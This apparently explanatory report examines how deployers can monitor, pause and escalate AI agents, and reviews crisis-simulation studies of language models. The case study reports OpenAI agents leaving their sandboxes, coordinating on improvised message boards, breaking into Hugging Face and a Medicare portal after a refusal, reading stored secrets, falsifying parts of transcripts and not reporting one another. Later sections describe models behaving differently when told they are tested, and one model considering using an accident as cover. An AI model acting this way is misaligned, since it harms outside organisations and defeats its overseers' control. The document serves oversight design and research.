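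China's experience shows that badly spaced levels can do harm. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute trading halt when the stock market fell 5% and a closure for the day at 7%. The market hit both levels on the first day. Three days later it hit both again within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the scheme. Many observers thought the halts had made the falls worse, because investors hurried to sell before the next one locked them in. The market was already weak, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the halts caused. Still, a gap of two percentage points left little room to use the first pause before the second level took effect.

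### When asking a person is worth it

Many triggers send a decision to a person without stopping the whole system. Asking costs staff time and delays the work, so it should prevent more harm than it causes. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, d the supervisor's detection rate, L the loss from a wrong action and c the cost of asking. Asking pays if

p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that each question prevents. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is wrong (p = 0.001), a wrong action costs $200,000 and asking costs $40. Without any review, the average loss is $200 an action. The value of asking then depends on the supervisor:

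| Detection rate | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Does asking pay? | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $120 | $40 | Yes | $80 |
| 0.1 | $20 | $40 | No | $180 |

The break-even detection rate is 0.2.

The second row means that the review is bad and the agent has too much authority for it. It doesn't justify letting the agent go ahead without review. That would be $20 cheaper than asking a supervisor who catches almost nothing, but it would still lose $200 on an average action, or $200,000 over 1,000 actions.

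The deployer could improve the review by giving the supervisor a better display and more time. If this raised d to 0.6, as it might, it would be worth doing even if it doubled the cost of asking to $80. The deployer could also narrow the agent's authority so that a mistake does less damage. If a limit on the action cut L to $20,000, the average loss without review would be $20, which the company might accept. If neither is possible and the action is worth less than $200 to the company, the agent should not take it.

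A deployer rarely knows p precisely, but it can use the formula to find the value of p above which asking is worthwhile. With d = 0.6, L = $200,000 and c = $40, that value is about one wrong action in 3,000. Judging whether an agent's error rate is above or below that threshold is easier than estimating the rate exactly.

Two of the formula's inputs, c and d, change with the number of questions. At $60 an hour, a 4-minute review costs $4 in wages, so most of a $40 cost would come from delay. As the queue grows, the delay gets longer and c rises. Tired reviewers also catch less, so d falls. Applying the formula to each type of action separately could therefore justify every request and still overwhelm the reviewers. The company should use values of c and d measured in a busy hour.

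The formula also leaves out the cost of refusing good proposals. If supervisors refuse one good proposal in ten, and each of those refusals costs $1,000 in lost service, that adds about $100 to the cost of each question. Asking would then cost about $140 and prevent only $120 of losses.

The calculation should not be used for some kinds of harm. If an action might kill someone, there is no honest figure for L, and an invented one can produce almost any answer. Averages are also misleading when one loss could end the organisation. Knight could not offset a $460 million loss against years of smaller savings, and it merged with a competitor the following year.

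Irreversible actions also need separate treatment. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on designing agents for regulated work, points out that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who approves it. For example, a manager's approval does not make deleted records easier to recover. The authority table should require approval for irreversible actions or forbid them, whatever the sum.

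### Agents that stop themselves to ask

Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint from a pause that the agent starts itself. A checkpoint stops the work at a set step, however confident the agent is. In the second case, the agent stops because its confidence is low, its information is contradictory or the task is outside its permitted scope. Checkpoints are easier to inspect, since a log can show whether each one took place. Pauses that the agent starts can catch problems that nobody foresaw, and they don't interrupt routine work.

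They depend on the agent recognising that it is in trouble, so an agent that is confidently wrong will carry on. Agents also differ a good deal in how often they ask, as the Claude Code and *SWE-chat* data showed. Safin and Balta warn that agents lose their users' trust if they ask too often or too vaguely.

It is better to treat an agent's own pauses as an extra safeguard, and to measure its uncertainty from outside where possible. The deployer can run the diagnosis twice and compare the answers, or check the agent's account of a fault against a monitoring tool outside the agent's control. Disagreement is a good reason to ask a human, but agreement doesn't prove that the diagnosis is right, because two runs of one model can make the same mistake.

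A limit on blocked actions is another trigger that does not rely on the agent's judgment. In Claude Code's automatic mode, when a second AI model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is available, it ends the process.

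Anthropic found that the second model wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. If those errors were independent, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 16 million tries, so a run that reaches the limit of three nearly always has a cause other than chance. The agent may be working towards an action it should not take, or the second model may keep misclassifying the same harmless request. A person should look in either case. The limit of 20 is less informative in a long session, because 5,000 harmless actions would produce about 20 false refusals. A company running agents around the clock would do better to count refusals per 1,000 actions.

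Neither limit notices what the second model lets through, because a missed action adds nothing to the count.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

Ending the process is a sensible default for a programming tool, since the half-finished code can usually wait. In other work, stopping halfway can cause an accident. The deployer needs a fallback plan for what the system and its staff do when someone stops the system or nobody answers an escalation.

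Sometimes the safe response is to stop one function and keep another running. A reactor is the clearest case. Immediately after shutdown, its fuel still gives off roughly 6% of the heat it produced at full power, and pumps have to keep removing that heat. The reactor at Three Mile Island had shut down hours before its core melted. Similarly, Knight could have cut SMARS off from the market at any moment, but it would still have needed a way to sell the shares it had bought by mistake.

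A fallback that depends on a correct diagnosis can also do harm when the diagnosis is wrong. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her and braked to a halt. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, which triggered a programmed response to pull over, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually safer than blocking a lane, but after any collision with a person, the better rule would have been to stay still until a human had looked, however the software classified the impact.

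The hypothetical electricity company needs two kinds of stop. In an orderly stop, an agent starts no new repairs, finishes or reverses its current step within two minutes, leaves the backup server running and records what it has done. This prevents it from leaving a billing database half moved to another machine. In an immediate stop, a separate program cancels the agent's passwords at once, even if that leaves a repair unfinished. The company should use the immediate stop when the agent itself may be the threat, because an orderly stop would let it keep its access for up to two more minutes.

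When the agents stop, people also have to do their work. If all 12 stop, that means 48 manual restarts an hour. At 5 minutes each, these would occupy four technicians, and the company must be able to find them at night. If it cannot, staff will hesitate to press the stop button. Stopping only the type of action that has gone wrong keeps more of the service running. This is usually enough unless the fault affects everything, as in the company-wide pauses that OpenAI ordered in 2026.

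### Five triggers for the invented network operator

Suppose that the company wants to know when restarts have begun to fail unusually often. In its trials 3% failed, so 48 restarts an hour would produce one or two failures in a typical hour. It can work out how often each possible level would raise a false alarm, and how likely it is to notice a real fault that pushes the failure rate to 20%:

| Level (failed restarts in one hour) | Average time between false alarms | Chance of noticing the fault in its first full hour |
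|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 days | 98% |
| 6 | 2 weeks | 94% |
| 7 | 11 weeks | 87% |

Six is a reasonable choice here because a false alarm every fortnight is bearable, and a fault missed in the first hour will probably be caught in the second. The calculation assumes that restarts fail independently. A shared cause, such as a bad network cable, would cluster the failures and set off more alarms, most of which would be worth attention.

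The company's first five triggers might be as follows:

| What it watches | Condition | What happens at once | Who must act | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One attempt to use a control-room computer, create an account or change a password | Immediate stop for that agent | Shift manager, within 5 minutes | Alarm goes to the on-call security engineer, and the agent stays off |
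| Behaviour | Six failed restarts in an hour, counting all 12 agents | No agent may restart a server | Shift manager, within 15 minutes | Technicians make all restarts by hand |
| Behaviour | Three refusals in a row on one repair | Orderly stop for that agent | Reviewer on duty, within 30 minutes | Repair goes to the shift manager, and agents may not reopen it |
| Uncertainty | The agent and a separate monitoring tool disagree about which server is faulty | No changes to either server | Reviewer on duty, within 15 minutes | Service stays on its backup, and the alarm goes to the shift manager |
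| Surroundings | The backup for billing fails, or the company declares a storm emergency | All agents may only read logs and run checks | Shift manager, within 10 minutes | Restriction stays, and the duty director gets a call |

A program that the agents cannot change should take the measurements and send the alarms. Each alarm should require a reply, since relying on emails that someone might not open would repeat Knight's mistake.

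The people listed in the table can take several minutes to respond because a program has already limited the damage. Without that automatic first step, the agents could make another 12 restarts before a 15-minute deadline expired.

The storm trigger is the most debatable because it takes the agents away just when the company may have the most faults to repair. In its favour, a storm can cut communications, keep technicians from reaching a site and produce combinations of faults that no trial included. If the company later tests restarts under storm conditions and they work, it could let the agents continue restarts during storms.

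Any supervisor can order a stop, but the company also needs a rule for lifting one. The shift manager could return a single agent to work after finding out why it stopped. If a trigger restricted all 12 agents, the company should require the agreement of the manager who signed the relevant row of the authority table, because the shift manager will be under pressure to resume repairs.

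## Getting a warning to someone who can act: OpenAI's agents in 2026

A trigger covers only conditions that somebody anticipated. Staff also notice odd behaviour that no trigger covers, but the person who notices it may lack the authority to stop the system or may not know that a colleague saw something similar last month. This happened at OpenAI several times before July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

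Many of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. It put the agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but an unreleased research model drove most of the intrusion.

Nearly everything known about the warnings comes from OpenAI, which missed them. It published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days they spent at OpenAI's offices for METR studying the agents' messages and transcripts. They looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so they can confirm much of what the agents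 did but not what the staff knew. Hugging Face saw only its own side of the attack, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later post-mortem.

### The warnings before the intrusion

Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared server, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or said what authority it had, whom it told or what it decided. A month later, agents were still exchanging messages on the server.

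On 27 June a security tool warned that something was probing computers in the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a way to move through the network. According to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the same staff "determined" that the run did not need to stop. If they only advised, someone else presumably had the authority to decide, and OpenAI has not said who. The responders also seem to have missed that agents had gained administrator access to the server the day before.

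Late on 4 July, a public holiday in the United States, heavy use by the agents brought the server down. Responders opened a security incident the next day and this time found the administrator-level break-in. They had the authority to take the server offline and cancel the agents' credentials, and did both. They had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident, and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

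The rebuild also wiped the message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand what communication between the agents meant. But one team had seen the agents' messages in May, and on-call staff had seen them in June. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board later that day.

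### From the intrusion to the public statement

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI could have stopped the runs, but nobody there connected them with the attack. Hugging Face detected an intruder but could only shut the intruder out of its own systems.

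Some of the agents recognised that they had left their assigned task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did. Deployers should therefore not rely on agents to report one another.

The accounts differ on when the attack began and why. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July, as Wijk and colleagues do, and treats the preceding days as preparation. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. The dates matter more than the motive for judging the response, because by Hugging Face's timeline OpenAI had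 two more days to notice an attack in progress.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had closed the flaw, begun replacing credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It knew an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not which model powered the agents. It had also changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

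On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Whoever asked evidently did not suspect OpenAI's own agents, and ExploitGym runs continued.

OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, about unusual activity involving the shared server's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took administrator control of a research cluster.

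The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while dealing with the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. As the software developer Willison points out, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the intrusion by making this request. OpenAI told Hugging Face so that day and made a public statement on 21 July.

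### Why the warnings did not stop the agents

OpenAI's alarms worked, but nobody stopped the run after an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. OpenAI claims in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, although OpenAI improved the monitoring methods during its investigation, with the benefit of hindsight.

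No one seems to have put the observations together. The team in May knew that agents were communicating and getting online, the on-call staff in June knew that they were moving through the network, and the leaders in July knew about an outage and a break-in. Each group could find a tolerable explanation for its own part. If one person had kept a list of strange agent behaviour, it would have had three entries in less than six weeks, all involving the same kind of server.

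The July responders also treated the incident as a server fault. They repaired the server quickly and competently, but the agents had the same reason to attack it as before. OpenAI later found 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. The agents that started after the rebuild faced the same apparently hopeless tasks and were just as persistent, so they were likely to look for another way out. A specialist in model behaviour might have seen this before the evaluations resumed.

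OpenAI also does not appear to have had a rule requiring a stop after an agent's first unexplained departure from its assigned scope. Without one, the on-call staff had to judge how dangerous the behaviour was, which required knowledge that other teams held. With such a rule, they could have made the much easier judgement of whether the agents had done anything their sandbox was supposed to prevent, as the agents clearly had on 27 June.

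### Judging the decisions fairly

OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and said in the summary it published the same day that they "should have". "Should have" seems right for 27 June, but is harder to apply to late May because so little is known about what that team saw and did.

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. Agents are meant to hack in ExploitGym, so the staff could expect some alarming network traffic, and they had found out where this traffic came from. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the staff had no earlier example to learn from. Hindsight also tends to make early signs seem more obvious than they were.

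The number of alerts also matters, but OpenAI has not published it. Letting the run continue was an ordinary judgment if the on-call staff had dealt with hundreds of similar alerts that month, but it is much harder to defend if this was the first time they had found supposedly isolated agents working together. Hugging Face uses AI to separate real signals from what it calls "daily noise", but it gives no figures either.

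The defence is weaker on the consequences of stopping. No customer depended on the run, and nothing would have overheated or crashed. A pause would have wasted some computing time and delayed some results. OpenAI had less to lose from a false alarm than a reactor operator or an air-defence crew would have, so weaker evidence would have justified stopping.

### Telling outsiders: the Medicare portal

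Warnings also have to reach people outside the organisation. On 18 June (the morning of 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal had refused it some information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent reached non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

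OpenAI discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of past agent runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account based on government documents tabled in parliament on 23 November. The documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, provides for security tip-offs from the public.

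Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the agent got in. OpenAI did not know what had happened for about the first 54 days, and after finding out it took another 29 to tell Australia. The agency then needed five days to find the email, confirm the flaw and act.

The agency's handling of the warning had weaknesses. The email arrived at 2:42 in the morning, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, although the agency has a security centre that works around the clock. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email. Services Australia had rated the incident "low" in impact. That rating was fair for the data, but it did not reflect the more important fact that an AI agent had treated a refusal as something to get around. OpenAI's responders had made a similar mistake in July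 when they concentrated on the damaged server.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*), but had now learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he replied that staff had seen the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*).

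Checking the facts first has some value because a vague warning can send an agency searching through the wrong system, but regular updates reduce that risk. A public warning can point other attackers to a hole that is still open, and the tabled documents show that Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. A private message avoids that problem. Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach by itself, so the agency had no other warning while OpenAI checked its facts.

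First assessments can also be wrong. In September, ministers described the agent's visits to three other Australian government websites as normal. The tabled documents indicate that it had first tried, unsuccessfully, to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. A company that waits to learn the full extent of an incident before telling anyone may wait for months.

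OpenAI has since moved faster. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours, and he attributed the speed to monitoring agents in real time during training.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities. The deadlines generally start when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

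| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to a national authority | 15 days at most, 10 for a death, 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028, with the other high-risk duties |
| AI Act, general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Developer to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | August 2025 |
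| SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, which was within all of these limits. It took 29 days to tell Australia, longer than the 15 days California allows and the five days in the EU code. But probably none of these deadlines applied to the Medicare breach.

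SB 53 covers only "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The breach of a statistics portal almost certainly does not qualify. The Hugging Face attack is less clear, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Lawyers could argue about whether that meets the standard. California keeps incident reports confidential, so outsiders cannot easily learn whether OpenAI filed one.

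The EU's duties for high-risk systems would not have covered either incident even if they had been in force, because OpenAI was training or testing models, not selling a high-risk system. The EU's duties for general-purpose models might cover the Hugging Face attack because GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but they are harder to apply to an unreleased research model.

These rules also require the report to go to a regulator, and none of the deadlines in the table covers telling the organisation whose systems an agent has entered. A regulator in Sacramento or Brussels might pass the warning on, but Services Australia needed it directly. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would support that.

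A strict deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had told Australia within 48 hours of recording the incident, and Services Australia had still needed five days, the portal would have stayed open for about 61 days instead of 88. OpenAI did not know about the incident for the first 54 days, and only better monitoring could have shortened that period.

### A rule for routing warnings

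A deployer can avoid much of this with a short rule that names one owner, sets a threshold, lets the people who see a problem stop the system, and gives a deadline for telling anyone affected.

The owner receives every report of strange agent behaviour, from any team, and keeps them in one list. Several people can investigate a warning, but only one is responsible for it. A named deputy takes over from the owner at night and during holidays.

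The threshold should not depend on proof of harm. A suitable wording would be: "An agent has done something that its instructions or technical limits should have prevented, and nobody on duty can explain why." Knowing which program caused an alert does not count as an explanation. On 27 June the responders knew which evaluation was responsible, but apparently not why its agents were working together.

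Whoever first sees such behaviour should be able to pause the agents involved without asking permission. Before a restart, the owner and someone who understands how the agents behave should both approve it. They should have an explanation of why the agents acted as they did and a fix for whatever the agents exploited. OpenAI stopped the agents' access on 5 July but let them start again two days later without that explanation.

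A time limit helps when responders are unsure whether an alert is real. OpenAI later adopted a rule that responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the company had applied this rule to the alert of 19 July, and someone had seen the alert promptly and rated it as severe, the runs would have stopped at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

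The deployer should notify affected people within a fixed time, such as 24 hours after finding evidence that an agent entered their systems. The first message can be incomplete, but it should include what the agent did, which system it touched and when the next update will come. It should go to a person who confirms receipt. If an email gets no reply within a few hours, the deployer should phone.

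The main objection is that staff will stop the agents too often. The invented electricity company can estimate how much working time it would lose. Its 12 agents work 2,016 agent-hours a week. If staff paused one agent for two hours, twice a week, the company would lose 4 agent-hours, or 0.2% of the total. If they paused all 12 each time, it would lose 48 agent-hours, or 2.4%. Either loss is acceptable if technicians can cover the urgent repairs. If pauses became much more frequent, the owner should find out whether the threshold is too low or the agents are behaving badly.

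Suppose a billing technician at the hypothetical company notices that the agents have begun leaving notes for one another in a log folder. Nothing has failed, so none of the company's five triggers would go off. Without a routing rule, the technician might wait until the next team meeting to mention it. Even a delay of eight hours, until the morning shift, would let the agents take another 1,920 actions.

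Under the rule, the technician pauses the agents that wrote the notes and calls the owner. The owner checks the list and finds that a colleague in another department reported unusual logins the week before. If the logs then show that an agent entered the systems of the outside firm that processes customers' payments, the owner has 24 hours to reach someone there. If the intrusion was a serious incident under the AI Act and the Act's high-risk duties applied, the company would also have to inform the agents' supplier immediately, and then the authorities.

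The payment firm might also be the first to notice, so the company should give its partners a telephone number that someone answers at night. The person who answers should have the same authority as the technician to pause an agent.

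## Preventing an AI system's action from escalating a conflict between states

If an AI agent enters computers belonging to another country's armed forces, those forces have to decide whether the intrusion was a mistake or the start of an attack, and they may prepare a response before they know. This makes the intrusion harder to resolve than one into a business partner's computers, where the company responsible can call and apologise.

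### How an action nobody ordered can start a fight

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. It spent nearly four minutes in Pakistani airspace before crashing near the town of Mian Chunnu. Pakistani officers could follow its path but could not tell from radar what it carried or whether anyone had ordered the launch. India acknowledged the accident two days later, after Pakistan had announced it, and eventually dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Nobody died and Pakistan did not fire back, but the two countries were not in a crisis at the time. During a border battle, Pakistan might have mistaken the same missile for an attack.

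The owner of an AI system may not know what it has done. OpenAI spent days unaware that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A government in that position could honestly deny an attack that its system had carried out, and other states would trust its later statements less once they learned the denial was false.

Leaders also need time to confer, and automated systems may not leave them any. If one side's drone fires by mistake and the other side's air defences automatically fire back, the exchange can be over before leaders on either side hear about the first shot. They would then have to discuss the return fire as well as the original accident.

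Two automated systems can also escalate in response to each other without either one malfunctioning. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a biology book on Amazon above $23 million. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first one's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, which at one round a day is a thousandfold increase in a month.

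Two weapons systems that respond to each other's attacks can escalate a conflict even if one always replies with less force than it received. If one side's system answers each attack with a times as much force and the other side's answers with b times as much, each full exchange multiplies the force by a × b. The fighting dies down if this product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. With a = 0.8 and b = 1.5, the product is 1.2, and ten exchanges multiply the force about sixfold. A commander can set a but usually does not know b, so a restrained reply rule is not enough. The system also needs a limit on how many replies it may make before a person reviews the situation.

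### Three nuclear false alarms

In each of the best-known nuclear false alarms, a machine signaled an attack and officers had minutes to decide whether to believe the warning, though none of these incidents involved AI.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) and three other American command centres falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had reached the live warning system. Officers opened a threat assessment conference, a call in which senior commanders judge whether an attack is real, and checked with the satellite and radar stations, none of which had detected a launch. The alarm lasted about six minutes. By its end, the president's airborne command post had taken off without the president aboard, and fighters were also in the air.

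On 3 June 1980, American screens again showed incoming missiles. The number of missiles shown changed erratically, and displays at different command centres did not match. Bomber crews started their engines while commanders conferred. The warning sensors had again detected nothing. A failed chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, had been putting 2s into messages that should have shown zero missiles. The same chip caused another false alarm three days later.

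The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner. A new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said that a real first strike would have used far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radar could not confirm that the alarm was false until enough time had passed for missiles to rise above its horizon. It then showed none. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile exhaust.

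| Alarm | Independent check | How far it depended on one person |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Satellite and radar stations, consulted during a conference | Little, because procedure brought in several commanders |
| June 1980 | The same sensors, plus displays that disagreed | Little, for the same reason |
| September 1983 | Ground radar, but only after Petrov had made his judgment | A good deal, though he could not order a launch |

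Petrov kept a false report from reaching his superiors as a genuine one, and popular accounts often credit him with preventing a nuclear war. It is hard to know how close the danger came. Some specialists on the Soviet forces think commanders would have waited for the radar whatever he told them, and much of the story rests on his own recollection.

The American checks worked because officers could get readings directly from the sensors instead of relying on the screen that had shown the warning. An AI system that merges satellite and radar data into a single probability of attack could remove that check without anyone intending it. Officers should still be able to see each sensor's readings separately, through at least one channel that bypasses the AI system.

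Practice probably helped too. Officers had to confer about a possible threat 147 times in the 18 months to June 1980, or nearly twice a week, according to a Senate inquiry. They had good reason to expect a false alarm, but during a real confrontation they might have expected an attack, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

### Language models in simulated crises

Several research teams have tested how language models behave when they play governments in a crisis. Most of this work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, eight agents running on the same model governed eight invented nations for 14 days. Every day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat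 and GPT-4-Base. Each simulation started from a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

All five models escalated conflicts to some degree, sometimes suddenly. They tended to build up arms against one another and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones. The most aggressive model was GPT-4-Base, which had not received the usual training on human feedback. Rivera and colleagues did not consider it representative of deployed models.

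Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the calm scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each version ten times. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. With the original instructions, the average score was 6.37. Nearly eliminating randomness in the model's answers cut it to 3.33. Asking the model to think about ways to calm the conflict before acting cut it to 2.76, a fall of 57%, and eliminated nuclear attacks.

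Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their result shows that a user can easily change a model's behaviour. But if fewer than 50 added words can make a model much calmer, other words might make it more aggressive. They tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76%. Models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from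 a minor one to complete surrender.

Testing GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have made it look much safer than it was. It was restrained in those games and lost all of them to the other models. When there was a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and the median of its most aggressive actions rose from nuclear posturing to above the level of a strategic nuclear threat.

Some of these results depend heavily on the game's rules. The side that acts more aggressively gains territory in proportion to the gap in aggression, and a big enough territorial lead wins the game. A model that makes concessions under these rules will usually lose ground, which makes it less surprising that no model made any. Random accidents also made some actions more aggressive than the model had chosen. A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46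 accidents and objects to including them in the models' totals. Both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from such accidents, and only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

The accidents are still the part of the experiment most relevant to actions that no one ordered. Only the side that had an accident knew it was one, and some models considered exploiting the confusion. In one game, Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing, because the opponent would see both as part of one strategy. A human government might suspect an opponent of using an accident this way.

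### Comparisons with human players

Two other experiments, unlike Payne's, included human players. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. They differed systematically on the rest, in ways that depended on the model and on whether it first simulated a discussion among the players.

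In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same briefings and choices as groups of students in four crisis exercises. The models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round ones. Each decision had three to six options, so random choice would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round.

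The students also chose harsher actions in the second round, and the severity of their choices fell somewhere in the middle of the models' range, so the models were not simply more warlike than the students. A supervisor should be more concerned that the models described their choices mostly in the language of cooperation and stability even as those choices became harsher, because someone who read only the explanations could easily miss the change.

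### How much the games say about a real staff

A model told to play a president, and given a menu that includes nuclear strikes, is in a very different position from one that drafts options for officers, who can question its assumptions, ask for alternatives and reject every option. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, make the related objection that these games provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy to favour threats, since that writing contains much more about showing resolve than about accepting defeat.

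League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, reply that future decisions may come from teams of people and AI systems, so the models' behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. However, their own games cast doubt on how general Payne's result is. Their AI players twice found a way out of a border crisis between nuclear powers. The players used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which one side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and also let players write their own moves, so they cannot tell which difference mattered.

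Rivera and colleagues anticipated part of the objection. They expect real users to give a model goals and historical background, much as their prompts did. They also warn that people might carry out its proposals with little thought, which would in effect let the model decide. That seems plausible given how often users of coding agents approve requests, but none of these games tested it. A better experiment would put real staffs through the same crisis with and without an AI adviser.

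Openly labelled tests may also fail to predict behaviour in service. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when he added a sentence telling them that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's ratings fell. He collected 12,800 answers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The questions were brief and artificial, but the result is a good reason not to announce the purpose of a safety test in the prompt.

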